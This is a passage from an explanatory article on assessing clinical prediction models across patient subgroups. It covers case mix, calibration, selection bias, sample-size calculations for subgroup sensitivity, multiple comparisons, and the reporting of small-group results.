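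Now suppose that patients in group A with a score of 20% really have a risk of 30%. Sensitivity in group A is then 39% (60 of 155), while the weighted figure is 41% (60 of 145). The remaining gap of nearly three points indicates an error in the model. The gap is small partly because half of the patients with that score in the comparison dataset are from group A.

Checking whether the remainder differs from zero amounts to testing for conditional independence, that is, whether the group still carries information about scores and outcomes once the control is held fixed. Pfohl and colleagues resampled their test data 10,000 times to get a confidence interval for each remainder. The procedure tests sufficiency when the control is the score. When the control is the patients' characteristics and the model does not use the group, it tests whether the group carries information about the outcome that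 the characteristics do not.

With enough patients, an interaction test would correctly show that the 29-point gap between groups A and B is more than chance, but it would not show that the mix of patients explains all of it.

Weighting by characteristics explains the gap when the groups differ only in their characteristics. Weighting by the true outcome explains it when they differ only in disease frequency and the model does not use group membership. Weighting by the model's score explains it in all four cases, provided the model gives the ideal prediction for each group. Matching the chest X-rays by age and prevalence was a simpler version of the same idea.

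### Simulated patients and census records

Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions in seven simulated settings: the four basic ones, two mixtures, and one in which the groups' characteristics barely overlapped. For each setting, they generated 70,000 records, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000.

In the first setting, the groups differed only in one characteristic, which averaged −2 in one group and 0 in the other. The published settings imply that about 28% of the first group and 50% of the second have the outcome, and that even an ideal model with a threshold of 50% detects only about 4% of cases in the first group, compared with 60% in the second. As the theory predicts, weighting by the characteristic accounted for the differences in performance here and where the groups barely overlapped, but not in the other settings.

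Adding the group as an input generally improved predictions, except in those same two settings. But sensitivity and specificity did not both improve, and a rise in one often came with a fall in the other, as in the table above.

The researchers then used census survey records from California for 2013 to 2018, split by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict whether each of 950,197 working adults earned more than $50,000, as 20% of Hispanic and 50% of white people did. The other was to predict whether each of 729,432 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% of Asian people to 51% of Black people.

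For predicting income, adding race and ethnicity helped only a little, and differences in characteristics such as age, education and occupation explained more of the performance gaps. For predicting insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and the recorded characteristics generally did not explain the gaps. The same kind of breakdown therefore needs different explanations in two tasks from the same survey. Because nobody knows the true causes in these data, the results cannot confirm the theory as the simulations can. The data are also not medical records.

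In one income-prediction example, scores for the smallest group, 8,910 people labelled "Other", did not mean the same as scores for everyone else. Adding race and ethnicity as an input didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group was too small a part of the data for the shared model to fit it well.

A badly fitted model can also pass these tests. Suppose the model gave everyone in group A the group's average risk, 13.5%. That score would be perfectly calibrated, because 13.5% of them have the disease, but the hospital would flag nobody and miss all 135 cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a lender could discriminate this way by ignoring information that would show some applicants to be good risks. Testing for sufficiency therefore also requires checking that the model makes good use of what is known about the people in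 each group.

### When the data leave people out

All of this assumes that the data represent the patients the hospital will use the model on. Hospital datasets often don't, because they contain only people who came in or were sent for a scan. Pfohl and colleagues show that such selection can invalidate both the subgroup breakdown and the tests meant to improve on it.

If selection into the training data depends only on characteristics or group, an ideal model that uses both still gives correct risks in the full population. Selection that depends on the outcome can distort the scores. In one simulation, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it. An ideal model trained on those data would give a score of 67% to someone whose true risk is 50%, and this error would be the same in both groups.

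In another simulation, selection depended on both outcome and group. The data included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only half of those with it in one group and a quarter in the other. Two people with a true risk of 50%, one from each group, would get scores of 38% and 24%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated within the collected data, so neither a calibration check for each group nor a weighted evaluation would reveal the error. The researchers could see it only because they had also simulated the full population.

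A study team usually can't check its data against the full population, so it has to find out how patients entered the data and state what it assumes about those who did not. The assumption that the labels are correct is equally important, because a model can be well calibrated to the wrong label. The hospital risk score that predicted cost, for example, was well calibrated for cost in both racial groups.

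### Why a narrow case mix lowers the AUC

The AUC avoids only part of the problem. It needs no threshold and does not depend directly on prevalence, so Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it a reasonable but imperfect measure. It still depends on the case mix, meaning the spread of risk and severity among the patients in a group.

It is easier to rank sick patients above healthy ones when the sick are mostly old and frail and the healthy mostly young than when all patients are alike. In the two-group example, the AUC is 0.79 in group A and 0.83 in group B, counting ties as half. In a third group, with half its patients at 20% risk and half at 60%, every predicted risk is still correct, but the AUC falls to 0.71 because nobody is at low risk. If every patient had a 20% risk, the AUC would be 0.5.

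AUC is especially prone to drop within subgroups when the subgroups are defined by age. A model that relies heavily on age does well at ranking 85-year-olds above 45-year-olds. Those easy comparisons are absent within a band of people aged 80 to 85, so the AUC in every age band can be lower than the AUC for all ages together.

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison of studies of a coronary heart disease model, in which the AUC rose by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age. The paper also examines QRISK2, a British model that predicts heart attacks and strokes, in 364 general practices. The average AUC was 0.83, with an expected range of 0.76 to 0.88 in a new practice. The AUC was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers. The paper suggests that case mix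 could be narrower in those practices, but also that the risk factors may have different effects there, which would be a real weakness in the model.

A model's AUC can vary across subgroups even when its calibration is good in all of them. The model in *Using Highly Detailed Administrative Data to Predict Pneumonia Mortality* had an AUC of 0.89 among patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.78 among those in intensive care, but it was well calibrated in every subgroup. Intensive care patients are all seriously ill, which probably makes them harder to rank by risk. This may not fully explain the lower AUC, because predicted risks ranged from 0.3% or lower to above 90% in every subgroup, including intensive care.

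Performance statistics alone rarely show why a model performs unequally across groups. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that a model's AUC tended to be lower in subgroups where the outcome was more common (correlation of −0.78). The paper calls this consistent with differences in case mix but not proof of them.

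Equal AUCs can mislead too. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a test that compares a model's AUC in two populations. The test showed a difference when only the case mix had changed. It showed none when the risk factors had weaker effects in the new population but a more varied case mix offset them. A varied case mix can therefore hide a model's poor performance in a subgroup. Reporting calibration and the spread of predicted risk alongside each group's AUC would help reveal this.

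### The case for equal performance

As the chest X-ray study pointed out, none of these explanations helps the patients whose disease the model misses. A sick person in group A has a 56% chance of being missed, compared with 27% in group B. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) argues that for a severe disease, sick people in every group should have the same chance of a correct diagnosis.

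*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criteria "equal opportunity", which means equal sensitivity across groups, and "equalized odds", which also requires equal false-positive rates. Its best argument is that requiring equal error rates gives the organisation using a model a reason to collect better data. If a model predicts badly for one group, that group usually bears the consequences, and the requirement shifts them to the organisation.

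Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of inferior data. In their analysis of criminal records from Florida, the model ranked Black defendants by risk slightly more accurately than white defendants (AUC 0.76 against 0.75), but it had a much higher false-positive rate for Black defendants because the distribution of risk differed between the two groups. When they made the Black defendants' scores progressively less informative, the false-positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

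Forcing equal sensitivity also does harm in the two-group example. The hospital could raise group A's sensitivity to 74% by flagging its patients from 20% risk upwards. This would catch 40 more cases but raise 160 more false alarms, and it would flag people in group A while ignoring people in group B with the same risk. A 50% threshold implies that catching one case is worth one false alarm, so by the hospital's own standard the change would do more harm than good. If the hospital decides that one case is worth four false alarms, it should lower the threshold to 20% for everybody. Sensitivity would then be 74% in group A and 90% in group B, which is better for both groups but still unequal.

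The hospital could also equalise performance by doing worse in group B. It would have to ignore nearly 120 of the 300 patients at 60% risk, and about 71 of those ignored would have the disease. Hardly anyone in medicine defends this. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) rejects such "leveling down" but keeps equal performance as the goal, to be reached by improving the information.

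Suppose a further blood test shows that 50 of group A's 200 medium-risk patients have a true risk of 60% and the other 150 have a risk of about 7%. The hospital now flags 150 people in group A and catches 90 of the 135 cases. Sensitivity rises from 44% to 67%, positive predictive value stays at 60%, and no one in group B is worse off. The original model's risk estimates were correct given its inputs, but the hospital could still collect more information.

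Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain when more data will help. They divide a model's error in each group into three parts:

- Bias, in their technical sense, arises when the type of model is too simple for the patterns in that group. The remedy is a more flexible model.
- Variance arises when the model depends too much on the particular patients in its training data. More patients from the group may reduce it.
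- Noise is what the recorded variables cannot predict even with unlimited data. Only measuring something new reduces it.

More of the same data should help a group if its error is still falling as researchers add training patients. Once the error has levelled off, they need different measurements or a different model. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting cancer patients' deaths varied by as much as 20% between groups.

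Petersen and colleagues describe a case in which noise may explain unequal performance. In an earlier chest X-ray study, models trained only on women still did worse in women than in men at detecting a collapsed lung and thickening of the lung's lining. Breast tissue partly hides the chest on these images, which may be the reason. If so, adding more women to the training data would not close the gap, but better labels might. In skin disease, further training on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the performance differences between skin colours.

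However, rules that require equal accuracy could harm disadvantaged patients. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, a 2026 paper, reaches this result with an economic model in which doctors care about their patients but also earn money by using AI. In the model, the harm can occur even if the groups differ only in how much it costs to improve the algorithm. The result is theoretical and depends on those assumptions about doctors.

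Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, accept that some gaps reflect biology and are not unfair, but still want developers to document them so that a hospital can restrict the model's use. For gaps that do need correcting, they say developers should choose between making the difference between groups as small as possible and making the worst-off group's result as good as possible. The best remedy for the heart-scan software depended on which goal was chosen.

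In medicine the second goal is usually easier to defend, because a patient gains nothing from another group's lower score. It also gives the hospital a reason to look for a better test even after a weighted evaluation has explained the gap. According to *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), whether unequal performance is unfair depends on the model's use, the people affected and the size of the difference. Published results should therefore include unequal sensitivity even when the mix of patients explains it, preferably with the number of patients and cases at each level of predicted risk. With those counts, a reader could repeat the calculation for groups A and B on real patients and see how many of the missed cases a better test would have to find.

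## How many patients a subgroup comparison needs, shown on tuberculosis detection

Counts for each group let a reader judge whether the group was large enough to support a conclusion. Software that finds tuberculosis on chest X-rays is a good example because the World Health Organization recommends a sensitivity near 90% for it and studies often report how many patients had the disease. Walston and colleagues calculated that a study comparing women and men needs about 139 of each with tuberculosis. If one patient in ten has the disease, the study must test roughly 1,400 women and 1,400 men. They judged that 14 of the 21 datasets they examined may be too small.

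### Where the 139 comes from

Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 90% and a study includes *n* patients with tuberculosis, the measured figure varies from sample to sample with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. Setting that distance to 5 points and solving gives

*n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3,

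which rounds up to 139. Dividing by the prevalence gives the number of people to test, 1,390 at 10%. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the same formula for prediction models in general. They suggest an interval no more than 10 points wide, which is the same as 5 points either side.

The total number of participants is therefore a poor guide to whether a dataset is large enough. One of the 21 datasets has 5,887 people but falls far short, because only about 16 of them had tuberculosis. Another has only 929 people but is large enough, because more than half of them had it. A third study tested 1,232 people and found the disease in 10%, which would be 123 cases, but Walston and colleagues report 139 in their article and 132 in their supplement. On any of these counts, the whole study had no more cases than it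 needed for each sex.

### Precision within a group and power to compare groups

With 139 cases, a study can measure one group's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. The study's power, meaning the chance that it detects a real difference between two groups, has to be calculated separately.

Walston and colleagues say that they used the Wilson confidence interval and a power of 80%. The formula in their supplement is in fact the standard one for comparing two proportions. They enter a sensitivity of 95% for one group and 85% for the other, and get 139.94. A study with 140 cases in each group therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 points. (The Wilson interval itself would require 141 cases for a margin of 5 points.)

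The two calculations agree because their multipliers happen to be nearly equal. The multiplier is 1.96², or 3.84, for a margin of 5 points, and (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2, or 3.92, for 80% power to detect a 10-point gap. As a rule of thumb, a study that measures each group to within 5 points can usually detect a gap of 10 points but will often miss a gap of 5.

Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% in men and 85% in women. The standard error of the gap is √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n* + 0.85 × 0.15 / *n*), or √(0.2175 / *n*). A test calls the gap significant if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in four studies out of five, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

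*n* = 2.8² × 0.2175 / 0.05² = 682.

The slightly fuller formula in the supplement gives 685.

| Aim | Cases in each group | People in each group at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Measure a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points | 139 | 1,390 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting 95% against 85% | 140 | 1,400 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting 90% against 85% | 685 | 6,850 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that two groups, both at 90%, differ by less than 5 points | 757 | 7,570 |

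With only 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex, a study has about a 24% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one sex and 85% in the other. If women and men in each dataset were equally likely to have tuberculosis, only two of the 21 datasets would have enough cases for that comparison.

Comparisons involving small groups need far larger studies. If a group makes up 5% of participants, a study needs 27,800 people to include 139 cases from that group, which is more than the 23,954 in the largest of the 21 datasets. Detecting a 5-point shortfall in such a group would take about 336 of its cases and about 67,000 participants overall. This is fewer than 685 cases because the other participants provide a large, precise comparison, but even with unlimited patients from other groups, the small group would need about 316 cases.

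### What 20 cases can show

Suppose a study has only 20 women with tuberculosis and the software detects 18 of them. The simple formula used above gives an interval from 77% to 103%, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. The formula fails because it calculates the standard error from the measured 90%, and with so few patients the true sensitivity could be quite different.

The Wilson interval fixes this by testing every possible true value. If the true sensitivity were 70%, the standard error for 20 patients would be 10.2 points. The measured 90% is 20 points higher, or 1.96 standard errors, so 70% is just compatible with the data. If the true sensitivity were 97%, the standard error would be only about 3.7 points, and the measured 90% would again be just compatible. The Wilson interval therefore runs from 70% to 97%, which means the software could be missing anywhere from three in ten women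 with tuberculosis to three in a hundred.

Whittle and colleagues suggest an easier correction for small groups, the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two detected and two missed patients before applying the simple formula. Its usual form gives 68% to 98% here.

Some researchers set a minimum group size instead. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, calculates error rates only for groups with at least 100 records, including at least 30 with the condition and 30 without. If a model detects 27 of 30 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. In the study's diabetes data, the smallest groups that met this minimum had 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, from only 38 and 24 patients. Two records from one patient resemble each other, so they provide less information than records from two patients. Researchers testing imaging AI face the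 same problem when they have several scans of each person.

No gap can be statistically significant if the group is very small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for the share of people a model selects, and the same logic applies to sensitivity. If a model detects half of all cases and a group has only four, the model would miss all four by chance one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% limit, so even the worst possible result would not be statistically significant.

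### Mistaking "no significant difference" for equality

A study with 139 cases of each sex would miss a true gap of 90% against 85% about three times in four. The result would probably be reported as "no significant difference between women and men", which readers could easily take to mean that the software works equally well in both.

*A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for preventing strokes in people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Of the 585 patients, 179 were women, and a subgroup analysis wrongly suggested that aspirin did not help women. The FDA then approved this use of aspirin for men only, and did not include women until 1998.

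A confidence interval for the gap makes the mistake harder to make. If the software detects 90% of 139 cases in each sex, the measured gap is zero, but its interval runs from about −7 to +7 points. A gap of 10 points is therefore unlikely. Showing that the detection rates differ by less than 5 points requires the whole interval to lie between −5 and +5, which takes even more cases than detecting a 5-point gap (last row of the table above).

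### Mistaking chance for a gap

Tests at the usual 5% level will also show a gap between two groups one time in 20 when there is no true difference. A study that compares women with men, each of four age bands with everyone else, and each of five racial groups with everyone else makes ten comparisons. If the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. They aren't independent, because they use the same patients, so 40% is a rough guide.

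A well-known demonstration that subgroup results can be unreliable comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attack in about 17,000 patients. Aspirin clearly worked. Within a month, 804 of 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 not given it. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains that the investigators then divided the patients by star sign to show how unreliable subgroup results can be. They looked at all 12 signs, picked out the least promising and combined them.

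| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin apparently did nothing for patients born under Libra or Gemini, and it appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns.

An interaction test would not have prevented this mistake. If each row had about as many aspirin patients as placebo patients, the test gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02 for these deaths, which would normally count as evidence that aspirin's effect depends on star sign. The p-value is misleading because the investigators chose the signs after seeing the results, from 66 possible pairs. An interaction test is reliable only if researchers choose the groups beforehand or correct for every comparison they looked at.

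When researchers choose age bands in advance, testing whether an effect differs by age can keep them from reading too much into a result in one band. *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* reports a trial in healthy older people in which aspirin seemed to halve the rate of one kind of stroke among those aged 85 and over. The result was significant within that group but was based on 14 strokes with aspirin and 24 with placebo. The test of whether the effect differed by age gave p = 0.15, and the researchers discounted the finding.

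The Bonferroni correction, the usual one for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each p-value must be below 0.005. It keeps false alarms rare but makes real gaps harder to detect. In this example, the number of cases needed in each group to detect a gap between 90% and 85% rises from 685 to about 1,160. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the correction after comparing every subgroup with all the remaining patients.

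Peto offers three partial remedies. Researchers can name one subgroup in advance and predict the direction of the difference. They can take the overall result as the best guide for each subgroup and give little weight to the subgroup's own figures. Or they can analyse a more common outcome, such as cancer recurrence instead of death, because more events give steadier results.

The second remedy suits prediction models poorly. A drug that prevents clots in one patient will probably prevent them in another, so it is reasonable to assume similar proportional effects until there is strong evidence otherwise. There is much less reason to assume that a model works equally well in every group, because its training data may include few people from some groups and differences in case mix alone can produce different sensitivities. The gap of more than eight points in the heart scans was not a chance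 result like the star-sign finding. Peto's warning still applies to a search through dozens of groups for the worst one, but it is a weak reason to ignore a large gap in a group the researchers were already worried about.

### Why calibration and AUC need cases as well as patients

The same limits apply to measures that use the whole range of scores, such as the AUC. A group of 1,000 people that includes ten cases provides 9,900 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient. But each sick patient appears in a tenth of the pairs, so one sick patient with an unusually low score could reduce the AUC by nearly 0.1.

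Assessing calibration takes even more patients, because researchers have to compare predicted and actual rates at low, medium and high risk. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* with a model that predicts which adults admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 studies, each with 100 patients of whom about 43 deteriorated, and assumed that the model's predictions were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. A team that ran one of these studies could have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

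For this model, Riley and colleagues and Whittle and colleagues calculated how many patients a study needs.

| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Of whom deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 30% | 0.1 | 413 | 178 |
| Ratio of observed to expected cases | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |

The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The number of patients needed to estimate the slope precisely usually determines the size of the study. Reaching that precision within a group that makes up 5% of patients would require about 19,000 patients overall.

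These numbers depend on how common the outcome is. In the COVID-19 example, 43% of patients deteriorated. If only 10% had, 347 patients would include about 35 cases, and the interval for an AUC of 0.77 would run from 0.69 to 0.85. Restoring the original precision would take about 940 patients, including 94 cases.

An older rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predicted risks are spread. If all the patients have similar risks, a study needs more of them to estimate the calibration slope. Subgroups often have a narrower case mix than the whole population, so a study of people in their eighties may need more patients than one of all adults.

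Researchers can do these calculations with the free software pmvalsampsize, which *External validation of dementia risk prediction models in the EPIC-Norfolk cohort* (2026) used for its main samples. Doing the same for every subgroup would take a few more minutes, provided the researchers can estimate how common the outcome is in each group and how the model's predictions are distributed.

The sample size the software gives for sensitivity needs checking when the expected sensitivity is close to 100%. At a threshold of 10%, the COVID-19 model has an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, and Whittle and colleagues calculate that 42 patients, including 19 who deteriorate, would give a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. But if the model detected all 19, the Wilson interval would run from 83% to 100%. Whittle and colleagues report that the Agresti–Coull interval also gives 42 patients, but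 that method adds about two detected and two missed patients, which makes the interval for 19 out of 19 more than 20 points wide. They point out that calibration normally requires a much larger study anyway, but a team that reported only sensitivity in a small subgroup could still recruit too few patients.

### A trial of 106,000 women that still ran short

Even very large studies can have few cases of the outcome that matters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

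The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without it, or 12% fewer with AI. The 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

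Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, a limit set in the protocol, not to show a reduction. The upper end of the interval is just inside that limit. This is the right way to support a claim of "no worse", because readers can see how large an increase the trial could have missed. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes Gommers as saying that the trial "was not powered to show superiority". For an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction, the trial would have needed about 570,000 women in each group, more than ten times as many as took part.

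The trial also reported sensitivity by age and breast density. Overall, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and Gommers and colleagues found the improvement consistent across age and density groups. In women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see, Hall reports 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, but gives no confidence interval. The overall figures imply about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the group screened without it. If a tenth of the cancers in each group were in women with extremely dense breasts, the 11-point gain would have a confidence interval from about −10 to +32 points.

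Finding out whether AI helps one group of women more than another is even harder. If researchers split a trial into two equal halves, such as younger and older women, each half gives a less precise estimate of AI's effect, and the comparison combines the errors of both. Detecting a difference between the halves as large as the overall effect would take four times as many women as detecting the overall effect itself. In the Swedish trial, a demographic group making up 5% of participants would have had only four or five interval cancers in each arm. Hall adds that the trial had no data on race or ethnicity.

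### Recruiting more patients and pooling studies

The most reliable remedy is to plan to recruit more patients from the small group. At 10% prevalence, a study that recruits directly from a group needs 1,390 of its members to reach 139 cases. If the group makes up 5% of patients, a study that enrolls patients as they arrive needs 27,800 participants to reach the same number. Direct recruitment takes money and time, and researchers have to know where to find the patients. They must also adjust the overall results, because a group that makes up 5% of a hospital's patients but half of a study would otherwise have too much weight in the average.

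Researchers can reduce recruitment further by selecting people who already have tuberculosis, since they need only 139 from each group. The 929-person dataset shows how much a high proportion of cases reduces the number of people needed. But the positive predictive value and calibration measured in such a study don't apply to ordinary patients. Patients from a tuberculosis clinic may also be sicker than those found by screening, which could make the software's sensitivity look too high.

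Many teams use existing data and cannot recruit patients. Riley and colleagues recommend that these teams calculate the expected interval widths before paying for a dataset. If the interval for Black women would run from 50% to 95%, the team can look for another dataset.

Pooling several studies also adds cases. Walston and colleagues found ten studies of the tuberculosis product CAD4TB and judged that only six had enough patients of both sexes. They conclude that no product has enough studies for a reliable pooled comparison. That may be too strict, since studies don't each have to be large enough to be worth pooling. Five of the 21 datasets, all from the same paper, have between 132 and 183 patients each and fall short of the standard. Together they have about 380 cases, which would be about 190 of each sex if the disease were equally common in both.

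Pooled studies differ in their patients, X-ray machines, thresholds and reference standards, and reported sensitivity in the 21 datasets ranges from 65% to 97%. If one study had mostly men and used a low threshold, adding up all the patients could create a gap in sensitivity between the sexes. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the gap within each study and then averaging the gaps, allowing for real variation between studies. This requires every study to report how many cases it had in each group and how many of them the software detected, which few studies do.

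### Borrowing information from similar groups

Statistical methods can get more information from the patients a study already has. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) presents one for groups such as Hispanic women over 80. The test data came from US hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. A sample of 5,000 included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Dividing the sample by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

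The usual approach calculates each group's result from its own patients alone, whereas structured regression fits one equation to the results of all 32 groups. The equation estimates a group's result from its sex, age band and race, from traits such as how often its members had been in hospital before, and from an adjustment for that combination of sex, age band and race. A penalty keeps each adjustment at or near zero unless the data support it. The result for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The equation would reproduce the ordinary results with no penalty and give every group the same figure with a very large one. The researchers chose the penalty size that best predicted data they had held back.

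Researchers tested structured regression on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the results from 73,988 admissions as the true values, drew 20 samples of 5,000 admissions, and compared each method's estimates with those values. Structured regression was much more accurate than the usual approach, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its 95% intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Another method's intervals were even narrower but missed the true value too often.

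Narrowing an interval by 20% is equivalent to having about 56% more patients, so a group of 25 would at best give the precision of a group of 39. That gain is useful, but small groups still have wide intervals. Herlihy and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between groups in the share of readmissions that the model missed. They concluded that the groups were too small for a firm answer, not that the model worked equally well in all of them.

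This method biases each group's estimate towards the average. The bias is easy to calculate with empirical Bayes, a simpler method that was about as accurate in their tests. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases overall, and groups' true sensitivities typically differ from that by about 5 points. If the model detects six of the ten cases in one group, empirical Bayes raises that group's estimate from 60% to about 83%. If it detects 60 of 100, the group's own data count for more and the estimate is 68%. If the group's true sensitivity is 60%, the estimate from ten cases is about 23 points too high and the estimate from 100 cases is 8 points too high. The method raises the estimate most for the group in which the model performs worst, so a study that uses such a method should print the raw counts beside the adjusted figures.

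Herlihy and colleagues also tested the method on speech recognition, using 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated each recording as independent, errors on recordings of Black men and women seemed to follow a pattern that race and sex, taken separately, could not explain. When they averaged the recordings for each speaker, the evidence for that pattern disappeared. They tested the method only on these two kinds of data, so researchers should check it before relying on it for medical images.

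Merging small groups is simpler and more common. It gives a precise figure for the combined group, but that figure may not apply to anyone in it. Suppose a model detects 54 of 60 cases in one group (90%) and 12 of 20 in another (60%). The merged group has a sensitivity of 82.5%, with an interval from 73% to 89%. If each group's true sensitivity is close to its measured one, that interval is too low for the first group and far too high for the second. Small size alone is no reason to expect groups to have similar results. Merging is easier to defend when there is such a reason, for example when the patients have similar skin tone in a study of skin photographs.

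### Publishing small numbers or leaving them out

Researchers who can't enlarge a group have to decide whether to publish its results. The argument for leaving them out is that readers remember the percentage and forget the confidence interval. If the software detects one of two tuberculosis cases among Black women, two cases are too few to support a headline saying that it "misses half of Black women."

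But even an imprecise result can reveal a serious failure. If software detects only two of eight cases in a group, the Wilson interval runs from 7% to 59%, so a true sensitivity of 90% is very unlikely. Eight cases can't show that the software is safe, though, because even detecting all eight is compatible with a true sensitivity of 68%. Leaving out every group below a minimum size would remove imprecise results but would hide serious failures. It would also reward companies for recruiting few patients from groups in which their product works badly.

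Intervals also show which conclusions are fragile. *Same Model, Different People* repeated its audits after changing how the computer did the calculations, such as how precisely it stored numbers. The audits produced 60 conclusions about whether a gap exceeded a limit of 5 points. Six of the 17 conclusions whose interval included the limit changed, and none of the other 43 did.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing the raw gap, its interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the study could have detected, and calling a group "unresolved" if the data can't show whether a gap exists. In its simulations, a true gap of 15 points was statistically detectable in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and 95% of runs with 120. "Unresolved" is a better label than "no significant difference" because it can't be mistaken for a finding of equality. A hospital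 that sees "unresolved" reported for Black women can decide to monitor the software's results in those patients itself.

Privacy is the strongest reason to hold back a small number. If a study at a named hospital reports that the software missed the only Black woman over 80 with tuberculosis, a neighbour who reads it and knows she took part will learn her diagnosis. Removing her row may not be enough, because a reader who sees 41 cases overall and 40 in the remaining rows can work out that the missing row had one case. Researchers then have to hide a second number or merge two groups.

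To protect patients without losing the data, the team can merge the smallest groups in the published table, state that it did so for privacy, and give the exact counts under a confidentiality agreement to researchers who are pooling studies.
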